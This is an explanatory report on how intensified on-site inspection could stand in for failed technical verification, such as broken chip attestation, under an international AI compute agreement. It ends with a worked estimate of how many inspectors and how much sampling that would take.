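# Intensified on-site inspection as a replacement for failed technical verification of AI compute

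## What surge inspection would have to replace

Verification lets each party to an international agreement check whether the others are keeping it. An agreement to limit the development of artificial intelligence (AI) would depend heavily on verification, because a state that held back while a rival carried on in secret would fall behind and get little safety in return. Proposals for such agreements usually combine several kinds of check: security features inside AI chips, cryptographic records of what the chips computed, monitoring devices outside the chips, and human inspectors who visit the data centers. Any of the technical checks could turn out to be broken after the agreement had come into force. The verifier, meaning the state or agency that does the checking, might then carry out a *surge inspection*, which is a temporary, large increase in the number, depth or frequency of on-site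 inspections in response to the failure of another check.

Nobody has tried surge inspections with AI, since no treaty on AI computing exists. The United States and China reached an understanding in November 2026 that humans must take part in major military decisions involving AI, but according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Claims about surge inspections of AI data centers therefore rest on calculations and draft texts, while the practical record comes from nuclear and chemical arms control.

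### Why agreements target chips

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives three reasons for regulating computing power ("compute") ahead of data, algorithms or finished models. Outsiders can detect the training of a large model because it requires a physical facility that uses a lot of electricity. Export controls and licences can prevent buyers from getting advanced chips. Compute can also be measured by counting the arithmetic operations that chips perform, and this count roughly indicates how capable the resulting model will be. Baker, Kulp and colleagues argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, that other resources would be poorer targets for regulation because electricity has too many other uses, while data and algorithms take up almost no space.

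New chips also pass through a handful of places where somebody could count them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and that the Dutch company ASML alone builds the lithography machines.

But counting chips does not reveal what they compute. Ansari examined the compute rules of the European Union and the United States and the voluntary British approach, and found that all three relied on figures that companies report about themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them. (A later order revoked the American reporting order in January 2025.) Rivals could hardly base a treaty on self-reported figures that they cannot check.

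### The four things a verifier must establish

Baker and colleagues start from declarations. Each party reports which large collections of AI chips it has and what it uses them for, and the verifier checks that the reports are correct and complete. "Large" here means thousands of high-end chips, and the activities in question run for several months. The task divides into four subgoals:

- 1.A: the declared work really did produce the declared models and outputs.
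- 1.B: the declared models, data and code have the properties that the agreement requires.
- 2.A: the declared work accounts for all large-scale use of the known data centers.
- 2.B: no party has hidden data centers, or large scattered stocks of chips, that it could use for violations.

Suppose a company declares that it trained a medical model on 5,000 chips over the spring. Subgoal 1.A is to check whether that training run took place as described, and 1.B is to check whether the model passes the safety tests in the agreement. Subgoal 2.A is to check whether the same chips were also used for something else that spring, and 2.B is to check whether the company or its government has chips in another building.

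If all four subgoals are met, they rule out every large-scale violation. But a rational cheat will target the subgoal where the detection probability (the chance that the checks find a violation of a given size) is lowest. If a regime would catch 90 percent of violations under three subgoals and 20 percent under the fourth, its real detection probability is about 20 percent, and adding inspectors to raise the 90 to 95 would not change that. However, Baker and colleagues add that a party might also split a violation into small pieces across several subgoals.

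They describe six redundant *verification layers* to guard against single failures. Each is a set of similar methods that could check compliance even if the other layers failed. One layer is in the chips, two use external devices (network taps and analog sensors such as power meters), and three rely on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If two independent layers each have an 80 percent chance of catching a violation, together they miss only 4 percent. If one breaks, the miss rate rises to 20 percent, and a surge would need an 80 percent chance of detection to bring it back to 4 percent. If the broken layer was the only one working, the surge has to achieve the whole subgoal alone.

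The second situation is more likely for now. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around both the chip-based and the external layers until research has advanced a good deal, and they rate the effectiveness of the three human layers as unclear. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a more recent survey with authors from both countries, likewise describes the available mechanisms as varying in maturity.

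### What each technical check reveals

An *attestation* is a signed statement by a chip or server about its identity and the software it is running. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes how one is produced and checked. As the machine starts up, the hardware computes a short digest of the software it loads and signs it with an attestation key, whose certificate traces back to a unique secret in the chip and from there to the manufacturer. A verifier on another continent can compare the digest with that of the approved software and check the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, without having to take the operator's word for what was loaded. Someone still has to read the approved software and establish that it does nothing forbidden, because the attestation only shows which software the chip loaded.

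Baker and colleagues would take the idea further, with chips that sign a certificate for each piece of work, recording which code and data produced a model. The same family of security features can keep data encrypted during a computation. A verifier could then test a model without seeing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model and are the company's most valuable secret), and the company could not see the test questions in advance.

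A *cryptographic commitment* is a short code, computed from a file, that fixes the file's content without revealing it. A developer might give the verifier a commitment to its training records every week. Months later, the verifier picks a week at random, asks for the records, and checks that they match the code. Any change to the records after the developer sealed them would produce a different code. A match does not show that the records were true when the developer committed to them, so the verifier also re-runs that week's portion of the training on chips it trusts. Baker and colleagues warn that even with re-running, a developer could fake results it never computed unless the verifier applies further tests.

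Network taps log a sample of the data moving between chips, between servers, or in and out of a whole cluster. The verifier looks for traffic that the declared work would not generate. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) places the tap on the connection between the data center and the outside world, which avoids touching individual chips. According to Baker and colleagues, manufacturers would have to redesign the hardware around the chips for a tap to capture everything passing between them. A tap on encrypted traffic is of little use unless the owner shares the key.

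Power sensors give the least detailed picture. The verifier compares the electricity the chips drew with what the declared work should have used, and an excess suggests that the chips were also doing something else. Ansari notes that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other work such as climate simulation, and that no published study gives a false-alarm rate. Baker and colleagues think that narrow error margins may require a sensor for every chip, which would mean millions of devices, although one per rack would be enough if the parties could accept wider margins.

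Baker and colleagues match most of these checks to subgoals. The entries for commitments follow from the role of fixed records in re-running and accounting.

| Subgoal | Chip attestation | Commitments and re-running | Network taps | Power sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.A Work produced the declared results | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1.B Models, data and code meet the rules | Yes | Indirectly, by fixing what the verifier tests | No | No |
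| 2.A All use of known sites accounted for | Yes | Partly, by fixing the declared side of the account | Yes | Yes |
| 2.B No hidden sites | Only if chips refuse unapproved work | No | No | No |

### What goes missing when a check fails

If attestation fails in a regime built on it, the verifier can at once no longer tell which software ran (1.A), whether the model on the test bench is the one in use (1.B), or whether the list of jobs is complete (2.A). Subgoal 2.B also fails if the parties had relied on chips that won't run without approval, because those chips depend on the same kind of security. It can still be met if they had relied on tracking each chip from the factory onward.

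Losing commitments does narrower damage. A developer that can alter its records after learning which week the verifier has chosen can make any story consistent, so subgoal 1.A fails. Subgoal 1.B then fails in practice too, because it assumes the declarations are accurate, and a safety test means little when nobody can say where the model came from. Under 2.A, power meters would still measure total use, but the developer could rewrite its declared work to match the totals. The search for hidden sites continues as before.

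Failures of this kind do happen. In October 2025, academic researchers reported that someone with physical access could extract the attestation keys of widely used server processors. Anyone who holds such a key can sign a false statement that looks genuine. SC Media reported that the finding also affected the protections on Nvidia's AI chips. Intel replied in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the finding did not change its position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope for the product. According to SC Media, AMD, the other large maker of these processors, took the same view, and neither company intended to issue a fix.

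That position is defensible for a commercial customer. Someone who rents a server worries mainly about intruders and the cloud company's software, and Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* describes the features as promising protection even against an attacker who controls all the machine's software. Under a treaty, the suspect owns the machine and the building, employs the guards, and may have a government's engineers and several months to work undisturbed. Baker and colleagues point out that chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and users might all work together against the verifier. That possibility rules out most of the usual ways of gaining assurance, which normally rely on trusting at least one of them.

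A repair would also be slow. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for limiting the damage from physical attacks, says that waiting for robust hardware fixes is unrealistic as of 2026. Replacing chips is expensive. Baker and colleagues put the price of four million Nvidia H100s, a standard AI processor, at $120 billion. Ansari cites an estimate that a related feature, counters inside the chip that meter its computation, would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to reach enough of the world's chips. If a sound attestation system took as long, a temporary surge would have to last between five and a half and eight years. External devices that fit onto existing chips might shorten that if someone had already designed and tested them.

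### Kinds of inspection

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes on-site inspection of chips as established and invasive. Drafters of AI agreements like it anyway. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include on-site inspectors and six include challenge inspections. These words cover rather different arrangements:

- A *routine inspection* is a scheduled or randomly chosen visit to a declared site, and it implies no accusation.
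- A *challenge inspection* is a short-notice inspection that one state requests of another because it suspects a violation. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for them.
- A *special inspection* belongs to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The agency may ask for one, beyond its routine visits, when it finds its information or access insufficient.
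- With *continuous presence*, inspectors stay at the site. Koopmanschap and Barten's own scheme begins this way, with ongoing physical access to the chips, and falls back on switching hardware off where verification cannot give assurance.

A surge could use any of these, and the choice matters politically. A chip flaw is not a violation by any state, so more routine visits would be the natural response, if the treaty allows the verifier to increase them. Challenge inspections fit badly because they begin from a suspicion about a particular state. Special inspections fit better because insufficient information is grounds for one, and a verifier that has lost its attestations has insufficient information.

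Baker and colleagues give inspectors a smaller role than a surge would. In their scheme, inspectors support the technical layers by checking a random sample of sealed equipment for tampering or by confirming where chips are. Visits to suspected hidden sites are among the supplementary methods, which cannot complete a subgoal alone. Whether more inspectors could replace a whole layer depends on four tests.

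Inspectors in a server hall can count machines, but they can't tell a forbidden training run from a permitted one by looking. Adding inspectors therefore helps only where they can observe what the failed technical check used to measure.

*Are there enough inspectors with the right skills?* Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Someone who can read serial numbers may not be able to recognise a doctored server, and hardware security specialists already work for other employers.

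Surge inspection would have to be timely, meaning that it detects a violation early enough for others to respond before the violation succeeds. Frontier training runs tend to last for months, so a surge whose inspectors take a year to recruit and train could begin after the forbidden model is finished.

A state may be reluctant to admit inspectors because data centers hold model weights and other people's data, and because it may suspect that the inspectors are spies. Arms control addresses these concerns through *managed access*, rules that let the inspected party shield sensitive items while still answering the inspectors' question. A state may also refuse entry altogether. Baker and colleagues observe that a verifier could presume a violation from the refusal, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. The other parties would then have grounds to act, but they still would not know what the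 chips had been used for.

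## What inspectors can establish inside an AI data center

In the earlier example, a company says it trained a medical model on 5,000 chips over the spring. In the autumn, the parties learn that the attestation system is broken, and inspectors arrive at the data center. They find rows of cabinets, cables and noisy fans, but the hall would look much the same if the company had used the chips to train a forbidden model.

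Inspectors can see the hardware in an AI data center, but they have to infer what it computed from evidence such as electricity use, a saved file or somebody's account of what happened. This is the central difficulty with using people to replace a technical check. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to computation being universal and fungible. Any suitable chip can carry out a given computation, and the result doesn't show which chip did.

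The table lists eight tasks inspectors could carry out and what each requires. The last column uses Baker and colleagues' subgoals: accurate declarations (1.A), models, data and code that meet the rules (1.B), no undeclared work at known sites (2.A) and no hidden chips (2.B).

| Task | Equipment | Cooperation needed | Subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips, matching serial numbers | Chip register, cameras, tools for opening servers | Entry to every room, servers taken out of service | 2.A (as a ceiling), 2.B in part |
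| Checking seals and enclosures | Photographs of the seals when new | Seals already in place, notice of every repair | 2.A and 2.B, in support of the count |
| Tracing network cables | Network plan, optical test instruments | Access to switches and ducts, sometimes rewiring | 2.A |
| Reading power meters | The inspectors' own meters | Access to the electrical supply, perhaps a brief look at code | 2.A |
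| Examining sample chips | Laboratory with scanning microscopes | Chips to destroy, the manufacturer's design files | None directly |
| Copying logs | Isolated computers on site | Complete records in readable form | 1.A and 2.A, 1.B in part |
| Rerunning declared work | A cluster that both sides trust | Code, data and saved models | 1.A, 1.B through tests on the same machines, 2.A in part |
| Interviewing staff | Private rooms, interpreters | Staff lists, protection from reprisals | All four, weakly |

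### Counting, seals and cables

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think physical inspections could begin immediately if states granted access. They rate checking the number and identity of chips as highly feasible within a year, but think secure location features inside the chips are at least two years away. Each state would register the locations of its AI chips, and inspectors would then visit and look for a random sample of them. Compiling the register could be slow because, as far as they knew, nobody kept a central record of the chips already in use.

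If the chip count matches the register, inspectors can establish how much hardware was in the building that day. They can also calculate the most work the site could do, since 5,000 chips running for 90 days provide at most 450,000 chip-days. If chips are missing, the company may be using them elsewhere. A thorough search can also find an undeclared cluster inside a known data center, which Baker and colleagues treat as one form of subgoal 2.B, but it can't find unregistered chips in another building. Inspectors also can't safely skip smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart expect that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could train a large model together.

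The count goes out of date when the inspectors leave. Seals and cameras keep it valid for longer by providing *continuity of knowledge*, an unbroken record of what happened to an item between inspections. If an inspector sealed a cabinet in January and the seal is intact in October, the chips inside are probably the same ones. Harack and colleagues point out that most seals reveal none of the company's secrets. But AI chips break down often, and every repair requires opening a cabinet and having someone check it again. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon make equipment fully tamper-evident against a highly capable state, and would therefore also monitor it with guards, cameras or other sensors.

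Inspectors can learn more by tracing cables, because some computations need particular wiring. When many groups of chips train one model together, they usually have to keep exchanging updates to it. Each exchange is about 200 gigabytes for a model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each, whereas a word of generated text takes only a few bytes. Scher and Thiergart would use this difference by dividing the chips into pods of, say, 128, with fast links inside each pod and outside links that are fast enough for text but far too slow for training updates. Inspectors could check this arrangement in person and with cameras, without seeing any code.

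For a rule against large training runs, this is the best use of extra inspectors in the hall, since it gives them something visible to check. It has drawbacks, though. The slow links might also block permitted work with images or video, and better methods of training over slow connections would weaken the limit. Inspectors would also have to rule out links that aren't on the plan, and Harack and colleagues warn that transmitters are now small enough to hide in other equipment or arrive on a small drone. The limit also works only from the day the operator rewires the hall, so it can't establish what happened before then.

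### Meters and laboratory samples

Inspectors who bring their own meters can measure how much electricity the chips use from then on. Baker and colleagues would look for unexplained excess electricity use, jobs that run suspiciously slowly, and detailed physical readings that don't fit the declared work.

Identifying what kind of work the chips are doing is much harder. According to Harack and colleagues, detailed power readings from inside a data center do not yet show this reliably, even when nobody is trying to hide anything. Scher and Thiergart add that a state could tolerate running its training 20 percent slower to make it look like a model answering queries. They suggest letting an inspector briefly review the code while the power meter is running. That session's reading would serve as a baseline for permitted work, and later inspectors would only need to compare new readings with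 it. They would not need a baseline to interpret a reading of zero, because a chip without power cannot compute.

Detailed readings also carry a risk for the company. Harack and colleagues cite a finding that someone who samples a chip's power draw 1,000 times a second can extract data from it, even when the chip's confidentiality features are on. Totals over longer periods don't carry this risk, so a cautious company will offer those instead. Inspectors can still use totals to estimate how much computing took place, but they can learn less about what it was for.

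Removing chips for laboratory examination provides limited assurance. Technicians would photograph a chip's top layer with a scanning microscope, strip it off and repeat the process through dozens of layers, then compare tens of billions of transistors with the design. Harack and colleagues call the feasibility of this unclear, and they know of no way to prove that two chips are identical. A clean result therefore applies only to the chip examined, which the process destroys. Cankaya mentions a subtler form of sabotage, in which the manufacturer changes only the trace impurities in the silicon and leaves the layout the same. An electron microscope would be very unlikely to show the difference.

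Random sampling still helps if a cheater has to alter a large share of the chips, because the sample will then probably include an altered one. It helps little if altering a single chip is enough to compromise a whole group. Laboratory examination may also fail to reveal how an attestation system was broken, because an engineer who copied a key out of a chip may have left the chip unaltered, and it would then look genuine and intact under a microscope.

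The laboratory is better used for testing simpler parts. The splitters that copy light from one optical fiber into two can consist of little more than fused glass, and an inspector can check them under an ordinary microscope. Cankaya proposes making such parts easy to swap, so that either side could remove one for testing with almost no notice.

### Logs, reruns and interviews

The company's logs are the first evidence about the spring. A scheduling program will normally have recorded which jobs ran, when, and on how many chips. The training program will have saved copies of the model as it ran. These files show what the company recorded, which may differ from what it did. Inspectors can look for contradictions, such as a large job in the schedule during a week when the meters show the hall nearly idle, but an operator with a few months' warning can remove them.

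The logs may also contain information about unreleased models and customers' data, so no company will want a foreign inspector to take them away. Managed access is already established for physical objects. Harack and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors have weighed objects, measured their exteriors, or inspected them under a shroud instead of looking at them directly. For data, the nearest equivalent is to have a machine process the files and give the inspectors only the answer to an agreed question.

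In the arrangement Cankaya describes, the examination would take place inside the company's building, in an isolated room that might hold as few as three racks of equipment. The company, the verifier and a third party would each supply computers that they trust. The company would feed the requested records into all three sets, which would check them separately, and a result would leave the room only if all three matched. The result would be very short, because the computers would have handled model weights and customer data, and even a few leaked bits could matter. A machine rigged to leak data could still do so one bit at a time by deliberately producing mismatches, so the parties would have to settle in advance how many faults they will tolerate.

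Inspectors can go beyond the logs by rerunning part of the declared work. If the company has saved copies of the medical model from 1 April and 3 April, inspectors can repeat the two days of training on trusted machines and compare the result with the 3 April copy. A close match is good evidence that the declared training produces the declared model. Inspectors can also run safety tests on the same machines, which serves subgoal 1.B.

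Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier supply, guard and operate the chips in those machines, while people whom the company trusts control the surrounding room. These people would block radio signals, watch what appears on the screens and make sure that nobody leaves with a storage device. Cankaya adds a precaution for machines that the verifier does not fully trust, which is to give them the inputs of the computation but withhold the result that the company claims. A doctored machine then cannot copy the claimed result and has to run the computation to pass.

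Reruns also help inspectors account for the site's total capacity. If they show that the medical model needed 400,000 of the 450,000 chip-days, 50,000 are left over, enough for all 5,000 chips to spend ten days on something else. As Harack and colleagues observe, the more of a finite resource the verifier can account for, the smaller any violation must be. But the rerun doesn't show that the company trained the medical model on these chips in the spring. The company might have trained it the year before, or somewhere else, and used all 450,000 chip-days for a forbidden project. To rule this out, inspectors need evidence of where and when the training took place.

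Rerunning requires mutually trusted computing infrastructure, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". It also requires access to code and model weights, which they expect could be among the most sensitive information a government has. Rerunning is the most informative of the eight tasks, but these requirements make it among the hardest to begin at short notice.

Interviews can provide evidence about what happened in the spring without relying on the company's machines. Scher and Thiergart think interviews are likely to be effective and cite strong precedent. Harack and colleagues see severe limitations when the stakes are high, because a state can keep witnesses away from inspectors or give the forbidden work only to people it knows to be loyal. Interviews seem more likely to work for a project with hundreds of staff than for one that a small, hand-picked team ran under the cover of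 an honest project. Even with a small team, separate interviews may produce contradictions that help inspectors decide which logs to request.

### Why a past training run cannot be measured again

When nuclear inspectors lose a camera or a seal, they can still reweigh the uranium it covered, analyse a sample and compare the results with the last figure they trusted. If someone has removed material, the new total will be lower.

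Training a model leaves no known mark on the chips, and their working memory holds only their most recent activity. Saved models are harder to account for than uranium, because a copy can leave the building without reducing the original, and deleting a model creates no shortfall in an inventory. The only evidence that may remain of a past training run is logs, saved models and meter readings, all of which the inspected party holds.

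Inspectors could at least check what is in the machines now. In the memory tests Cankaya describes, the verifier fills a machine's memory with random data and then requests randomly chosen pieces of it within a time limit. An operator who had kept a forbidden model in that memory would not have room for all the random data and could not answer in time. The test would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a whole pod, and hours for its disks. Experiments are at an early stage. If the method worked, it would give inspectors a clean starting point for the autumn. But the test would erase whatever the machines still held, so inspectors would have to secure any evidence about the spring first.

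Inspectors would be much better placed if someone other than the company had kept records before technical verification failed. Suppose network taps had sent the verifier cryptographic commitments to the data center's traffic throughout the spring. The company could not then invent different traffic in October. Under Cankaya's scheme, the company must store the traffic or be able to reproduce it exactly, and the verifier can demand any part of it later. If the company can't produce traffic that matches the commitments, it fails the check outright. The verifier can also re-examine old traffic with better software, so a company trying to hide cheating in the spring would have to guess what later software might look for.

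Meter readings sent directly to the verifier would limit how much the company could later change its account of its workload. Photographs of seals or footage from the inspectors' own cameras would show whether chips had been brought in or removed.

Any such record needs to have left the company's control at the time, and to have come from a device that did not rely on the feature that later failed. A commitment that an AI chip signed with its attestation key is doubtful for any period after someone might have copied the key, and nobody may know when that period began. If the chips left the factory with the flaw, the verifier may have to treat every record that depended on those keys as unproven.

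### Secrecy and scale

Harack and colleagues are optimistic that inspections can protect secrets, because a walk through a data center mainly reveals the building's layout, the hardware and the connections between machines, which is more or less what an inspector has come to check. They compare such inspections with those under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, when American and Soviet inspectors worked at far more sensitive sites after long negotiations over the procedure. They also advise states to keep military equipment away from AI data centers so that inspectors don't come across it, but they expect armed forces to object to revealing where all their chips are.

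This optimism is reasonable for counting chips, checking seals and tracing cables, but not for examining logs and rerunning computations, which are informative because they involve the company's code, data and models. The tasks that expose the fewest company secrets are mostly those that provide the least evidence of what the chips were computing. An inspected state might therefore readily agree to a large increase in visits to the data hall and still refuse the few tasks that could replace an attestation.

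For Harack and colleagues the key remaining problem is scalability. Even one detailed inspection of a single AI data center might be a substantial task, and they consider it infeasible to inspect all the world's AI chips fully at short intervals. They would limit physical inspection to three uses:

- confirming that all the hardware in a data center complies with the agreement;
- re-examining small parts of it after repairs or in a challenge inspection;
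- making random visits, if some checks on what the chips are doing can only take place on site.

They believe a reasonable number of inspectors could manage all three uses. A single thorough check of the hardware after a failure would fit the first. A surge of inspections meant to replace continuous attestation would fit none of them, because it would require frequent, detailed visits to the same chips.

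Scher and Thiergart seem more favourable to inspection, writing that greater access, such as physical inspection, can often substitute for technical methods. But their claim that inspectors could start at once is about finding and counting chips. They describe verifying what known chips are doing as difficult, and for that they look to bandwidth limits, reruns and new monitoring hardware. More inspectors on site would help to install and check these measures, but would not make them unnecessary.

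Cankaya would go further and eliminate manual inspection wherever possible, partly for secrecy and partly because the system would have to screen millions of computing jobs a day. The design is "low-trust" because neither side has to trust the other's chips. Guards, cameras and sensors continuously monitor who enters the building, which devices they touch, and whether the servers give off suspicious radio signals or sound. Inspectors check random samples of the optical parts and confirm that the taps are connected correctly, but they don't inspect the silicon in depth. The verifier receives commitments to the traffic from the taps, and any later questions are handled in the isolated room.

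If attestation failed in a regime of this kind, little would change, because the regime would not depend on it alone. A regime that relied on attestation would need time to become as resilient. Cankaya's target for deployment is weeks or months, but the paper is a working draft, and engineers have not yet validated the cross-checking hardware or tested it against attacks. The design also leaves the search for hidden data centers to other methods. Still, it suggests that in the first weeks of a surge, the extra inspectors could do more by installing taps and meters, tracing the cables around them and guarding the doors than by looking at chips, provided that somebody had already built and tested the equipment.

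### Inspectors who depend on the broken check

Intensified inspection adds protection only if its findings remain reliable despite the technical failure that prompted it, and some of an inspector's most convenient tools depend on the same technology. For example, an inspector could identify each chip by sending it a random number to sign with its private key. One person at a terminal could check thousands of chips a day this way. But if the operator has copied the keys, they can use another computer to sign for chips that have left the building. More inspectors using the same method would get the same false result. Scher and Thiergart note that a stolen key would also let the operator fake a chip's location.

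A printed serial number can identify a chip without the key, but only if nobody has moved the label. Harack and colleagues mention putting adhesive glitter on the chip and photographing it as a cheap alternative for registers that rely on occasional visits. The glitter pattern is random and very hard to reproduce, so a matching photograph at the next visit shows that the chip is the same one. If inspectors first apply the glitter after the failure, they can track each chip from that day onward, but its earlier history remains unknown.

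The chip manufacturer's management software raises a similar problem. It can list the chips in a server and report how busy they are, but it runs on the operator's computer and takes its figures from the chips' built-in software. Attestation was supposed to confirm that the built-in software had not been altered. Now that attestation has failed, an operator can replace that software undetected and make it report false figures.

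Both sides may also distrust the inspectors' instruments. Cankaya would never trust an information-processing chip made outside the country that relies on it, even after inspection, and that rule covers digital power meters as well as servers. The inspected party may suspect that the meter is a spying device. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on one simple, published design for such instruments and take random samples apart. The parties need to prepare for this when they draw up the treaty, because there will not be time during a surge.

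Inspection tasks can be sorted by whether their findings would still hold if the operator had a copy of every chip's key. Counts by eye, readings from a meter the verifier trusts, and reruns on the verifier's own machines would still hold. Log entries signed by the chips could be entirely false. The usual evidence that the model being tested is the one in service could also be false, because it relies on attestation. Network taps could provide that evidence instead. The verifier would pick recorded answers at random, put the same questions to the tested model with the same settings, and check whether the answers matched. Without taps or some other independent record, inspectors could test a model for weeks and still not know whether it was the one people were using.

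## A worked case: inspectors, skills and time after chip attestation fails

Suppose researchers show that an engineer with physical access can modify an AI chip so that it signs false statements about the software it is running. Every AI chip in use has the flaw. The parties to an agreement that relied on attestation give the verifier 30 days to find out by inspection whether anyone has exploited the flaw.

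Depending on the assumptions, this would take anything from about 200 inspectors to more than 40,000. Most of that range comes from one choice, which is how few altered chips the inspectors must be able to find. The base case makes these assumptions, none of which describes a real agreement:

- There are 200 declared sites with 100,000 AI chips each.
- Inspectors must be able to detect 1,000 altered chips at a site, and they accept a 5 percent risk of missing all of them.
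- They recognise every altered chip that they examine.
- Each chip takes two person-hours, which includes shutting down the server and opening it.
- Inspectors work in teams of ten, eight hours a day with no days off, and lose two days to travel for each site.

The total of 20 million chips is close to the 20.2 million that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. Spreading them evenly over 200 large sites is a simplification that helps the inspectors by limiting the number of journeys.

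### The size of the sample

Inspectors do not have to examine every chip. If they pick n chips at random from the N chips at a site, any particular altered chip has a chance of about 1 − n/N of escaping. If there are d altered chips, the chance that all of them escape is about (1 − n/N)^d. The inspectors want this to be no higher than β, the risk of a miss that they accept. Solving for n gives:

n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

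If 1,000 of a site's 100,000 chips have been altered (d = 1,000, N = 100,000), inspectors need to sample about 300 chips to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered chip (β = 0.05). If only ten have been altered, they need to sample about 25,900, more than a quarter of the chips at the site. A sample of 300 would give them a 3 percent chance of finding any of those ten.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker 2023) uses a slightly more cautious formula, which allows inspectors to draw the same chip twice. The required sample is almost identical for 1,000 altered chips, but it is about 30,000 for ten, because repeated draws become common when the sample is a large share of all the chips.

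An operator gains nothing by spreading altered chips over many sites. The 300 chips are 0.3 percent of a site. If inspectors examine that share of the chips at every site, they have the same 95 percent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 altered chips whether these are in one building or in 200. If an operator had ten altered chips at each of 200 sites, or 2,000 in all, the chance would be above 99 percent. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a scheme for monitoring large training runs by sampling chips, and deals with collusion in the same way. If several owners might each contribute a few chips to a forbidden run, the verifier treats them as one owner and samples from all their chips together.

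But the inspectors do have to visit every site. If all 1,000 altered chips are at one site and the teams visit 20 of the 200, they have a 10 percent chance of choosing the right one, however many chips they examine at each.

The inspectors also need a complete chip register to draw the sample from. Nuclear facilities give the IAEA an itemised inventory of their material. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) considers an equivalent for data centers that would cover chips, other processors, memory, storage and networking hardware. Krawec rates its feasibility as low for now, because no international body has the power to demand such lists. Compiling them after attestation fails could take up much of the 30 days.

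The list is only useful if the chips stay where they are. An operator whose site is inspected on day 25 has had 25 days to swap altered chips for sound ones. Baker suggests several precautions against such shuffling, including random timing, short notice, cameras, inspectors at the exits, and a minimum time that a facility must keep each chip before shipping it on. In the worked case, the verifier could forbid all movement of chips from the first day and choose the serial numbers only when a team arrives. Neither measure would stop an operator from repairing an altered chip in place, if the alteration is reversible.

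### Checks that miss altered chips

The base case assumes that inspectors recognise every altered chip they examine. If they recognise one only with probability p, each altered chip has about a 1 − pn/N chance of escaping detection, so the sample must grow from n to n/p to keep the same chance of detection. A site that needs 300 examinations in the base case would need 600 if p is one half and 3,000 if p is one tenth.

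When few chips are altered, n/p can exceed the number of chips at the site. With ten altered chips and p at 0.2, the formula gives a sample of about 129,000 chips for a site that has 100,000. Even if inspectors examined every chip, they would have an 11 percent chance of missing all ten altered ones.

If p is zero, as it may be when an attack only copies a key out of the chip, even examining all 20 million chips would find nothing, whether or not anybody had cheated. The verifier therefore has to know what traces the attack leaves before it recruits anyone. Shavit is fairly optimistic about finding traces, arguing that most hardware attacks damage the chip in ways that would be nearly impossible to hide from a later inspection, especially if the chip has tamper-evident packaging. This may well be true of most attacks, but inspectors have to deal with the particular attack that succeeded,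 which may be an exception.

Even when p is above zero, the verifier may not know its value. The verifier could estimate it by mixing deliberately altered chips with sound ones and counting how many its inspectors find, but only for alterations it knows how to make. Checks on what the chips are doing have a similar problem. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training with 95 percent accuracy from measurements such as power draw and network traffic. The operators in those tests were cooperative, and nobody has systematically measured how well the method works when operators disguise their training.

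False alarms would also take up time. If inspectors wrongly flagged 1 percent of sound chips, a worldwide sample of 60,000 would produce about 600 false alarms, or three per site. Someone would have to resolve each one before the verifier could accuse a state or clear it.

### From chips to inspectors

At two person-hours a chip, 300 chips take 600 person-hours. A team of ten supplies 80 person-hours a day and finishes in seven and a half days. With travel and rounding up, each site takes ten days, so a team can cover three in the month. The 200 sites need 67 teams, or 670 inspectors.

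Visits of this size have precedent. Baker cites an IAEA description of inventory checks at large nuclear facilities, which can take up to ten inspectors 7 to 14 days. In the worked case, every visit would require that much effort.

If inspectors need to detect only alterations of 10,000 or more chips at a site, the sample falls to about 30 chips. A team of ten examines them in one day and spends two more travelling. It can cover ten sites in the month, so 20 teams, or 200 inspectors, are enough. The sample has shrunk by 90 percent but the staff by only 70 percent, because the inspectors now spend most of their time travelling. Smaller teams would lose less working time to travel. Pairs would need four days at each site, and 80 inspectors working in pairs could cover all 200 sites.

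The table changes one assumption at a time. Where teams of ten would fit the period badly, it uses a more suitable size.

| Change to the base case | Chips examined per site | Inspectors needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 670 |
| 10,000 altered chips at a site matter | 30 | 200 |
| 100 altered chips matter | 2,950 | 5,400 |
| 10 altered chips matter | 25,900 | 46,000 |
| Accepted risk of a miss is 1 percent | 460 | 1,000 |
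| Inspectors recognise half of altered chips | 600 | 1,200 |
| Each chip takes half an hour | 300 | 290 |
| Each chip takes eight hours | 300 | 2,200 |
| 14 days available | 300 | 1,400 |
| 90 days available | 300 | 230 |
| 2,000 sites with 10,000 chips each | 30 | 2,000 |

The last row has the same number of chips worldwide as the base case, and inspectors examine the same 60,000 of them, but this takes three times the staff because there are ten times as many journeys. Sending inspectors in pairs would reduce the staff needed to 800. The real distribution of chips is probably closer to this row than to 200 identical, very large sites, so the base-case staff figure is likely to be too low. It is also too low because it assumes inspectors take no days off. With one day off a week, each team would have time for only two sites, and the base-case total would rise to 1,000.

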